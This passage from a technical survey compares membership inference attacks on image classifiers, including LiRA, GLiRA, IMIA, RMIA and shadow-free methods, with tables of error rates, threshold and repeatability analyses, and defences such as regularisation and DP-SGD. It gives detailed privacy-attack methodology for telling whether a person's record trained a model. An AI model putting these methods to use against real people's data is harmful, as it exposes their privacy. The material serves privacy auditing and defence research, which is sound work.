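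Galichin and colleagues trained the students on pictures that were not in the target's training data. They got the best results when the students learned only from the target's outputs, without the true labels. They measured the mismatch between student and target in two ways: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities, and the squared difference between raw scores. A tester who sees only probabilities can recover the raw scores almost exactly by assuming that they add up to zero, which turned out to be nearly true.

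GLiRA uses as many models as a typical LiRA attack (Galichin and colleagues trained 128), but the tester doesn't need to know the target's design. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% against a ResNet-34, using the squared-difference version of GLiRA.

| Dataset | LiRA, ResNet-34 shadow models | LiRA, VGG16 shadow models | GLiRA, ResNet-34 | GLiRA, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
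| CIFAR-100 | 9.1% | 6.6% | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

On all three datasets, student models with a different architecture from the target outperformed ordinary shadow models with the same architecture. However, they were compared only with offline LiRA, whose AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.510, barely above guessing. An auditor with IN models can run a much stronger attack. The advantage may also depend on the set-up. When Purdue researchers later tested both attacks on ResNet-50 models trained on 10,000 images, GLiRA identified 0.9% of members on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%, the same as offline LiRA.

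### IMIA: ten models in place of 256

That comparison comes from Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, whose own attack, IMIA, takes the copying idea further. Distilled models show only how the target behaves on records it didn't train on. IMIA also produces IN models, in two stages:

1. The tester trains a model for 100 passes to copy the target's probabilities on a random part of the tester's data. The loss gives extra weight to the true class and to the strongest wrong class, since these determine the hinge score. The result is an imitative OUT model.
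2. The tester continues training the same model for 20 passes, now on the true labels of a chosen set of records. The result is an imitative IN model for those records.

In the online form, the chosen set contains the records under test. In the offline form, the tester doesn't have those records yet, so IMIA uses stand-ins, the 100 records of each class on which the target has the lowest loss. To test a new picture of a dog, the tester averages the IN models' scores over the dog stand-ins and uses the average as the missing IN mean. A mean for each class is more specific than one IN curve for all records, but every dog picture still gets the same mean.

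The score is then

(s − μ_out)² − (s − μ_in)²

where s is the target's score on the record. This equals 2(μ_in − μ_out) times the distance of s from the midpoint, and Brännvall points out that it is the same score as BASE2, with separate means and a constant spread. The gain must therefore come from the models and not the formula. Du and colleagues' own test supports this: with ordinary shadow models in place of the imitative ones, the online TPR on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, and with standard distillation it fell to 2.8%.

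They used ten imitative models for IMIA and 256 shadow models for LiRA. These are the TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, offline | CIFAR-100, offline | CIFAR-10, online | CIFAR-100, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.9% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 18.0% |
| RMIA | 0.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| IMIA | 3.4% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 19.8% |

On one A100 GPU, the online IMIA attack on CIFAR-10 took 7 hours, while LiRA took 142. When Du and colleagues could train many imitative models, fitting full Gaussians to them worked better than the simple score, in line with Brännvall's rule.

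In these figures, IMIA outperforms LiRA in a twentieth of the running time, but the saving applies to only one target. Ordinary shadow models don't depend on the target, so an auditor can reuse them on every model trained with the same recipe, or take each of them in turn as a target. Imitative models copy one target and can't be reused for another. At the reported running times, LiRA becomes faster overall after about 20 targets, so measuring error rates over 256 targets would take far longer with IMIA. IMIA also needs the target's probabilities for every class, and its TPR drops noticeably when the tester's data come from a different source.

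Du and colleagues also write that, because the full LiRA attack takes days, papers commonly use a version with 64 or 128 shadow models as the strongest baseline, which makes new attacks look better than they are. The criticism is fair, but the size of the distortion varies. On Brännvall's 12 combinations, going from 64 to 254 models raised LiRA's average TPR at an FPR of 1% by less than two points. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Du and colleagues saw substantial gains for online LiRA all the way to 256. A new attack that doubles the TPR of a 64-model LiRA is probably stronger than LiRA, but a lead of a point or two is very little evidence of that.

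### Many shadow models from one run

*Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains many shadow models at once with a mixture of experts, a network that has several interchangeable versions of each layer. A network with four layers and four versions of each has 256 possible paths, and each path can serve as a shadow model with its own assigned training records. Extra terms in the loss make the paths differ more, and a short final round of training makes each path behave more like a model trained alone. Four such networks, with 64 paths taken from each, replaced 128 separate models for online LiRA and cut the training time by 82% to 91%. On CIFAR-100, the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 55% to 53% with a ResNet-18 and from 36% to 31% with a VGG16. Paths that share layers aren't independent, so using more than 32 from one network brought almost no gain. The tester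 must also rebuild the target's design as a mixture of experts.

### No shadow models

Quantile regression, which Bertran and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces shadow models with a helper model trained only on non-members. For each record, the helper predicts a threshold that the target's score would exceed on only a chosen share of similar non-members. The tester calls the record a member if the target's score is above that threshold. Unlike shadow models, the helper can stay small however large the target is, but each FPR needs its own helper, and tuning the method takes several more. In tests by Zarifzadeh and colleagues, the attack's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.615, against 0.720 for LiRA with 254 models, and it caught 0.08% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. It did better on ImageNet, where its AUC of 0.708 beat online LiRA with two shadow models but not with four.

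*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (September 2026) queries the target model on many records similar to the one being tested, instead of querying many shadow models on that record. The tester picks the most similar pictures from held-out data, or generates variations of the record with an image generator, and fits the OUT Gaussian to the target's φ on these neighbours. The neighbours can't be too similar to the record, because a target that memorised it will also be unusually confident about near copies. They can't be too different either, because the target's φ on them would then be uninformative about the record.

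An auditor who trained the target can also use a copy of the model saved early in training, before it has memorised much. The same paper scores the neighbours on that copy and the record itself on the finished model. With neighbours from held-out data, this raised the TPR on CIFAR-100 at an FPR of 0.1% from 74.9% to 99.0%. Saving the copy takes almost no extra work, but an outsider rarely has one.

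With both refinements, the method caught 85% of members on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%, against 97% for offline LiRA and 23% for an earlier attack without shadow models. These rates are high because the researchers deliberately mislabelled every record they tested, which forces the model to memorise it. They also reported the best result over 36 settings of the image generator and chose the early copy that showed the most leakage, so the 85% is optimistic. The relative gap to LiRA widens when the developer protects the model. Under DP-SGD, the neighbour method caught 2.5% of members and LiRA 12.2%. Under RelaxLoss, a defence without a formal guarantee, they caught 21% and 69% respectively. An auditor who relied on neighbours would therefore overrate both defences.

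### Which attack is strongest

Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA beats LiRA at any budget. Later comparisons mostly disagree once LiRA has many models:

| Comparison, all online | FPR | LiRA, TPR | RMIA, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarifzadeh and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 254 models | 0.01% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Zarifzadeh and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 254 models | 0.01% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Du and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 256 models for LiRA and 128 for RMIA | 0.001% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
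| Du and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 256 and 128 models | 0.001% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Bai and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 128 and 64 models | 1% | 55% | 53% |
| Brännvall, average of 12 combinations, 254 models | 1% | 28.3% | 19.7% |

With 254 shadow models, RMIA's lead over LiRA in the RMIA paper is small enough that the two attacks can fairly be considered tied. Across the ten target models, the TPRs on CIFAR-100 had standard deviations of about two percentage points, four times the gap between the attacks, and LiRA had a slightly higher AUC. On CIFAR-10, RMIA's lead was about one standard deviation.

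In the other papers, RMIA trails LiRA by too much for chance to explain. The different FPRs can't explain the gap either, because Du and colleagues found RMIA behind at both 0.1% and 0.001%. The number of shadow models probably isn't the cause, since RMIA gains less from extra models than LiRA does. But the target models differed. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked small WideResNets trained on 25,000 images, and Du and colleagues attacked ResNet-50s trained on 10,000.

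The RMIA scores may have differed too. Zarifzadeh and colleagues tuned theirs for CIFAR by softening the confidences before dividing them, combining the 18 copies by majority vote, and comparing each record with every non-member of the target. Brännvall used plain confidences. On that scale, a model at 0.9999 scores only 1% higher than a model at 0.99, so the differences that φ spreads out nearly disappear, and those differences matter most for confident identifications. A smaller set of population records would also produce ties at the top of the ranking. Nobody has yet run the two versions of RMIA on the same models, so how much of the gap comes from tuning is unknown.

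With few shadow models, the best attack depends on the data. In Brännvall's eight-model tests, BASE1 beat the released LiRA code on CIFAR-10 but did worse on average. With only one or two models, RMIA and BASE are better choices, because online LiRA is impossible with one and weak with two.

RMIA's biggest gains are offline, where the LiRA baseline is in doubt. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the released code for offline LiRA on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUC of 0.552, while Carlini and colleagues had reported 0.674. They acknowledge the gap and note that two earlier papers, one of which Shokri also co-wrote, show it too. They also found that querying extra copies of each picture raised offline LiRA's TPR but lowered its AUC, from 0.561 with one query to 0.550 with 50. This points to the way the code combines the copies as a possible cause of the gap. If offline LiRA's AUC were 0.674, RMIA's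 offline lead would shrink from 0.165 to about 0.04.

An auditor doesn't have to choose among LiRA, RMIA and BASE in advance. All three use the same shadow models, so the auditor can compute every score from one table of outputs with almost no extra computation. Reporting whichever score comes out highest on the target would exaggerate the leak. It is safer to set aside one shadow model as a practice target, pick the best score there, and use only that score on the real target.

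## What a positive result shows about one record

A positive result means that the target model is more confident about a record than the tester's OUT models, which are shadow models trained without that record. The developer may have trained the target on the record, or may have trained it differently from the shadow models. An auditor can rule out the second explanation by using the developer's own data and training recipe, but an outsider has to guess both.

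### When the shadow models don't match the target

In the mismatch tests by Carlini and colleagues, the attack worked just as well when the shadow models shared no training pictures with the target, but its TPR at low FPR fell when their pictures came from a different source. A wrong guess about the target's data augmentation hurt the attack more than a wrong guess about its network design or optimizer. That makes sense because the tester uses the augmentation guess twice, to train the shadow models and to choose the altered copies for the queries.

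Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, got a much worse result with shifted data. They trained 20 shadow models on CIFAR-10 pictures and a target model on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Online LiRA did about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.505 and a TPR of 0.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. With matching data, the figures were 0.601 and 0.3%. In the 2022 test, where the shift ran in the opposite direction, the AUC rose, so the effect of shifted data is hard to predict.

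All of these tests set the threshold after looking at the target's scores on known non-members. This keeps the FPR at 0.1% however bad the match is, so a mismatch only lowers the TPR. An outsider can't set the threshold this way, so a mismatch can also raise the outsider's FPR. Suppose a record's OUT values of φ have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 3 for the outsider's models and 5 for models trained the developer's way. The outsider sets the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% at 6.09, but about 14% of the developer's models would exceed it without training on the record.

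### From a positive result to a probability

Even with perfectly matched models, an FPR of 0.1% doesn't mean that 99.9% of accusations are right. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged records that really are members, also depends on π, the share of members among the records that the tester checks:

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In the 2022 result on CIFAR-10, the attack had a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. If a tester checks 100,000 records and 1,000 of them are members, the attack flags 84 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so only 46% of the flagged records are members. The table repeats this calculation for other values of π and for the stricter threshold at which the same attack had a TPR of 2.2%.

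| Members among the records checked | PPV at an FPR of 0.1% | PPV at an FPR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 69% |

A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 84 at the looser threshold and 2,200 at the stricter one. If one record in 100 is a member, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 84 to 99 at the looser threshold, which is again a 46% probability. When members are rare, the attack needs a stricter threshold, even though it then finds fewer of them.

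The fair coin in the membership game sets π, the prior probability of membership, to 50%, a convention for comparing attacks. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report TPR and FPR because they don't depend on π, which testers often don't know. In a real case, π depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. It might be high for a patient of the one clinic that supplied the data, and it would be tiny for a stranger.

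PPV describes a whole batch of flagged records, including those that passed the threshold easily. For one named record, the tester can multiply the prior odds of membership by that record's Λ. Record A from the earlier examples had a Λ of 42, so its probability of membership is 98% if half of the candidates are members, 82% if a tenth are, and 30% if one in 100 is. These probabilities are only as accurate as the estimated curves, and a Λ computed from many altered copies of a record is too extreme to use this way.

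### Models that leak less

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues argue that most published figures come from models that leak more than a well-trained model would. To test this, they attacked models trained with different recipes, targeting each of the 256 models per recipe in turn.

The baseline follows the 2022 recipe. The second recipe adds stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training records too closely. For pictures, it adds rotation, random colour changes, 10% dropout and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels, and it doubles the weight decay. The third adds transfer learning, in which the developer takes a network already trained on ImageNet and trains it briefly on the new pictures. The table gives the online attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, with thresholds taken from the target's own scores.

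| Dataset and recipe | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR, per-example variance | TPR, global variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
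| CIFAR-100, with transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Traffic signs, baseline | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, with transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Shopping records, baseline | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Shopping records, regularised | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the TPR falls almost fourfold with stronger regularisation and twentyfold once transfer learning is added, while accuracy goes up. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues conclude that developers can get this protection without losing accuracy. That holds for their transfer-learning models, but regularisation alone lowered accuracy by about 1 point on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 points on the shopping records.

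The fall in TPR is also smaller than it looks, because global variance gives the stronger attack once the CIFAR-10 models are well regularised. With the stronger variant for each recipe, the TPR falls about threefold with regularisation and twelvefold with transfer learning. An auditor who used only per-example variance would overestimate how much protection the safer recipes give.

In this transfer-learning experiment, the attack tests only the pictures used in the final, brief round of training. The ImageNet pictures used to train the starting network could still leak. This test is enough for a hospital that adapts a public model to its own scans, but not for anyone who appears in the public model's training data.

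### The loss ratio as a warning sign

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues link these differences to the loss ratio, which is a model's average loss on new records divided by its average loss on its training records. The baseline CIFAR-10 models had an average loss of 0.0032 on training pictures and 0.2272 on new ones, a ratio of 71, but their accuracy was only six points higher on the training pictures. Accuracy doesn't measure the rest of the gap, because a picture counts as correct whether the model gives the right label a probability of 90% or 99.99%. Those two probabilities are 7 units apart on the φ scale that LiRA uses.

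Across 41 training configurations, models with a higher loss ratio were generally easier to attack, and models with a ratio below 2 leaked far less. Computing the ratio requires no shadow models, so a developer can track it during training.

The ratio is only a rough guide, because the TPR rises little once the ratio is large. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a small Wide ResNet, adding Cutout, which blanks out a square of each picture, to flips and shifts cut the ratio from 714 to 26, but the TPR fell only from 8.5% to 5.9%. Two other recipes had the same ratio of 1.59 but TPRs of 1.9% and 1.2%. The ratio is even less reliable for comparisons across datasets. In the table above, the CIFAR-10 baseline has seven times the ratio of the CIFAR-100 baseline but leaks less. The baseline for shopping records has a ratio of only 1.7 but leaks more than the regularised CIFAR-10 models.

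A low ratio can also mean that the model has learned little. With excessive weight decay, one model had a perfect ratio of 1.00 but an accuracy of only 18.9%. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues advise reading the ratio alongside the test loss and accuracy. Because the ratio is an average over all records, it gives no information about any single record.

### Thresholds set without the target's data

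An outsider has to choose a threshold without a list of the target's non-members. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues simulate this with the other 255 models. They find the threshold that gives the intended FPR on each model's own non-members, then apply the median of those thresholds to the target. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for an intended FPR of 0.1%, with per-example variance.

| Recipe | TPR | Actual FPR | PPV, 1 in 2 members | PPV, 1 in 10 | PPV, 1 in 100 |
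|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.2% | 0.10% | 99% | 92% | 51% |
| Regularised | 2.8% | 0.19% | 95% | 73% | 22% |
| With transfer learning | 0.6% | 0.11% | 84% | 37% | 5% |

For the best-trained models, an outsider who expects one in ten candidates to be a member would be wrong about most of the people flagged. The bad thresholds that Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues emphasise as a cause matter little at this FPR. If the FPR for the regularised models had been exactly 0.1%, their PPV at one member in ten would have been about 75% instead of 73%. The PPV falls mainly because the attack catches fewer members while the number of false accusations stays the same.

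At an intended FPR of 0.001%, error in the shadow-based thresholds lowers the attack's PPV on the regularised CIFAR-10 models by about 5 points, though the reported gap is much larger. With these thresholds, the PPV is 91% when one record in ten is a member and 67% when one in 100 is. With thresholds set on the target itself, the reported PPV is 100% for every recipe and every value of π, but this is an artefact. An FPR of 0.001% allows only a quarter of a false positive among 25,000 non-members, so the threshold ends up just above the highest-scoring non-member, and the attack makes no false positives by construction. A correctly set threshold with the same TPR would give a PPV of about 96% at one in ten and 71% at one in 100.

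That error is spread very unevenly across targets. The 256 regularised targets had an average FPR of 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. Since a rate can't be negative, at least one target must have had an FPR above 6%, which alone would account for most of the average. By the same reasoning, one target in the offline attack had an FPR of about 66%. So the borrowed threshold probably works reasonably well on most models but fails badly on a rare exception.

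An outsider with a single target can't tell from the shadow models whether that target is the odd one. As a partial check, the outsider can score records that can't be members, such as photographs taken after the model's release. If the attack flags 66% of them, something is wrong. Using global variance also seems to avoid the problem here. With it, the online attack's average FPR was 0.002%, its TPR was 0.64% (against 0.22% with per-example variance), and its PPV was 97% if one record in ten is a member.

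### Do repeated attacks flag the same records?

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues ran the experiment 12 times on CIFAR-10 with the regularised recipe, using the same settings and 256 new models each time. They counted an image as flagged in a run if the attack identified it as a member for at least one of the 128 target models trained on it. They also ranked the images in each run by a more stable score, the median log Λ over the models trained on the image minus the median over the others. The table compares flagging with ranking, with the length of the ranked lists chosen so that about as many images appear in all 12 runs as with flagging.

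| Selection | Shared by two runs | In either of two runs | Shared by all 12 runs | In any of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at an FPR of 0.001% | 954 | 2,142 | 367 | 4,833 |
| Top 2.24% of the ranking | 816 | 1,426 | 368 | 2,280 |
| Flagged at an FPR of 0.1% | 4,239 | 8,454 | 2,748 | 18,132 |
| Top 10.38% of the ranking | 4,327 | 6,053 | 2,749 | 8,101 |

At an FPR of 0.001%, two runs share about half of the images that either one flags, and all 12 runs share only 7.6%. When the researchers also varied the batch size, the augmentation and the network design, or used transfer learning, the overlap fell to 2.5%. They conclude that nobody should use a single run to pick out a small set of vulnerable records.

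The advice is sound, but the 7.6% makes the attack look more erratic than it is, because it is a share of all the images flagged in any run. A typical run flagged about 1,550 images, and 367 of them, roughly a quarter, were flagged in all 12 runs. The rule for flagging an image is also very loose. An image that the attack catches on only one in 200 of the targets trained on it will still be flagged in about 47% of runs. That image will almost certainly go unflagged in at least one of 12 runs, even if its exposure is the same in every run.

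Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues also applied a stricter rule to the same models, counting only the images that the attack caught on at least 64 of the 128 targets trained on them, with no false positives on the other 128. Across the 12 runs, 401 images met this rule, although the average TPR at this threshold was only about 0.2%. None of the 401 met it in every run, so exposure is hard to measure reliably even for the most exposed images.

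The rankings are steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between two runs over all 50,000 images, where 1 means an identical order. The top 500 lists from two runs had 330 images in common, and about 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 500 stayed in the top 6%. An auditor who wants to protect the most exposed records can therefore take a longer list than seems necessary, or combine the lists from several runs.

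Wang and colleagues attacked one fixed target six times, each time with new shadow models. They did this with LiRA and five other attacks that involve randomness, and measured the overlap in the members that each pair of repeats identified. The average overlap was below 0.4 at an FPR of 10%. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues quote this result for an FPR of 0.1%, where an attack flags far fewer records. At that FPR, for most of the attacks, fewer than 10 of the 15,000 members were identified in every repeat.

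Most of the disagreement came from the random choice of which records each shadow model trained on. Starting all the shadow models from the same initial weights changed the overlap by at most 0.05.

In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the records that every repeat of LiRA had flagged. More than 95% of these were members, compared with half of all candidates, even though each repeat on its own allowed an FPR of 10%. Most of the gain from repeating the attack came within the first six repeats. Some attacks were also much more consistent on 300 pictures that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

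### How much more shadow models would help

Disagreement between repeated attacks has two sources, and more shadow models remove only one of them.

The attack is noisy because the tester estimates each curve from a limited number of values. Wang and colleagues gave LiRA 20 shadow models, or ten values per curve. Suppose the target's φ for a record is 3.5 true standard deviations above the OUT mean, and the tester uses the offline test with a cut-off of 3.09 for an FPR of 0.1%. Estimation errors push the record below the cut-off in about a quarter of repeats with ten OUT values, and in about 3% with 128. With unlimited shadow models, every repeat on the same target would use the same curves and produce the same result.

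Wang and colleagues found that more shadow models made LiRA only slightly more consistent, and the disagreement remained large. This is not surprising, because the errors shrink with the square root of the number of models and many records lie close to the cut-off. Measuring how much disagreement is left at the scale of the 2022 attack would require repeated 256-model attacks on one fixed target. The 12 runs by Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues don't measure this, because the targets changed as well.

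The target model is the other source of variation. A developer who trains the same model twice gets two slightly different models, and a record may stand out in only one of them. Even with perfect curves, the attack at an FPR of 0.1% would detect record A in only 57% of the models trained on it, and more shadow models can't raise that figure. The same kind of variation makes the verdicts on language models unstable. As with those verdicts, a positive result is still strong evidence, since only 0.1% of models trained without record A would pass the cut-off, but a negative result is weak evidence.

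A negative result from LiRA also doesn't show that other attacks would fail. Wang and colleagues ran LiRA and the attack of Ye and colleagues on the same 20 shadow models. Together, the two attacks identified about twice as many members as either did alone. Wang and colleagues recommend combining several attacks, each repeated several times, and their combination had a higher TPR at an FPR of 0.1% than any single attack. But part of the gain may come from the extra models, because six repeats of LiRA use 120 shadow models and the single repeat used for comparison uses 20.

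### Measuring how exposed one record is

Measuring a single record's TPR at low FPR takes a great many shadow models. Jälkö and colleagues used 4,096 to get reference values at an FPR of 1%, which is ten times looser than the usual 0.1%. Their rescaled scores came close to the reference with only 64 models. This makes the dataset average reliable with few models, but an average reveals little about one person.

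For single records, they suggest an AUC calculated directly from the two fitted curves, a measure they take from another 2026 paper:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Φ is again the share of the standard normal distribution below a given value. Record A has an AUC of 0.98, record B 0.59 and record C 0.56. The formula uses only the four numbers that LiRA already estimates, so the auditor doesn't have to count rare events in the tail. But it can miss a record that the attack exposes only occasionally, though with near certainty when it does. Errors in the estimated curves also carry over to the AUC, and Jälkö and colleagues leave open how many shadow models the formula needs.

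Drawing all training sets from one fixed pool biases these figures too. Correcting for this bias lowered the estimated TPRs in their experiments, including those on CIFAR-10. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues trained each model on half of a fixed pool, as Carlini and colleagues had done, so an attacker who has only fresh samples from the population may learn even less than their TPRs suggest.

### Why an auditor can discount some of these objections

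Several of the objections apply only to an outsider. An auditor who holds the training data knows which records are members and can use them to set the threshold on the target. The value of π doesn't matter either, because the auditor isn't trying to find out who is in the data. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues accept this, describing thresholds set on the target as the auditor's view of the worst case, and still consider LiRA a useful auditing tool.

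The auditor needs enough non-members to support the reported FPR. If an attack flags none of 25,000 non-members, the true FPR could still be as high as about 0.012% at the 95% confidence level, which is 12 times the 0.001% the threshold was meant to give. Using many models as targets in turn gives a much tighter estimate.

The auditor's main concern is the most exposed people, whose TPR can be far above the average, as Aerni and colleagues found. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues show that better training lowers the average, but their 401 images show that some records can remain exposed even when the average is very low. Their paper doesn't follow the same records from one training recipe to the next, so it can't show whether regularisation protects the most exposed people as much as it protects everyone else.

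They also argue that the models most open to attack are the least suitable for sensitive fields, which demand accurate, well-regularised models. This is often true, but they note exceptions. Models trained on scarce or unbalanced data, such as a small set of patient records, can overfit despite the usual remedies. The data may also change over time, or an attacker may get access to the model's weights.

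A low LiRA score is only a minimum for how much an attack could extract, because a better attack might extract more than LiRA did with these shadow models. In the 2022 CIFAR-10 model, the LOSS attack found no confidently identifiable members, but LiRA then found about 2,100 at the same FPR. Setting a maximum for any attack requires a mathematical guarantee.

### Very little noise defeats the attack

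Differential privacy provides such a guarantee. If a training method has privacy parameters ε and δ, then for every record and every possible attack,

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, no attack can have a TPR above about 0.27% at an FPR of 0.1%. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the formula sets no useful limit at that FPR, though it still caps the TPR at about 3% when the FPR is 0.001%.

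DP-SGD clips each record's contribution to an update to a maximum size, C, and adds random noise in proportion to C. The ratio of the noise to C is the noise multiplier. Carlini and colleagues trained simple networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of clipping and noise, then ran LiRA on them.

| Clipping size C | Accuracy, no noise | AUC, no noise | Accuracy, multiplier 0.2 | AUC, multiplier 0.2 |
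|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.0% | 0.674 | 73.9% | 0.517 |
| 5 | 78.5% | 0.644 | 77.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 61.3% | 0.527 | 62.8% | 0.527 |

Clipping alone weakened the attack, and adding a small amount of noise (a multiplier of 0.2) brought it close to guessing. With C at 5, this noise lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, to 77%, though that is far below the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's 92%. A multiplier of 0.2 gives an ε above 5,000, at which the formula's upper limit on any attack's TPR is 100%. A multiplier of 0.8 gives an ε of 8, but it cut accuracy to 37% with C at 10 and 43% with C at 5.

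So the noise defeated the attack in a range where the theory gives no guarantee. These results are compatible because the guarantee has to cover the most exposed record possible, against an attacker who knows all the other training records and sees every update. LiRA uses only the finished model's outputs, and its AUC here is an average over ordinary pictures. Carlini and colleagues call a very small amount of noise an effective defence against their attack, and the experiment supports no broader claim.

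A low LiRA success rate doesn't prove that the models keep their members private. LiRA performs poorly when signals are weak, and simpler attacks overtook it as Brännvall added noise. Unusual records may also remain exposed when the average record looks safe. In the 2026 tests on deliberately mislabelled records, LiRA still identified 12.2% of the members of a model trained with DP-SGD.
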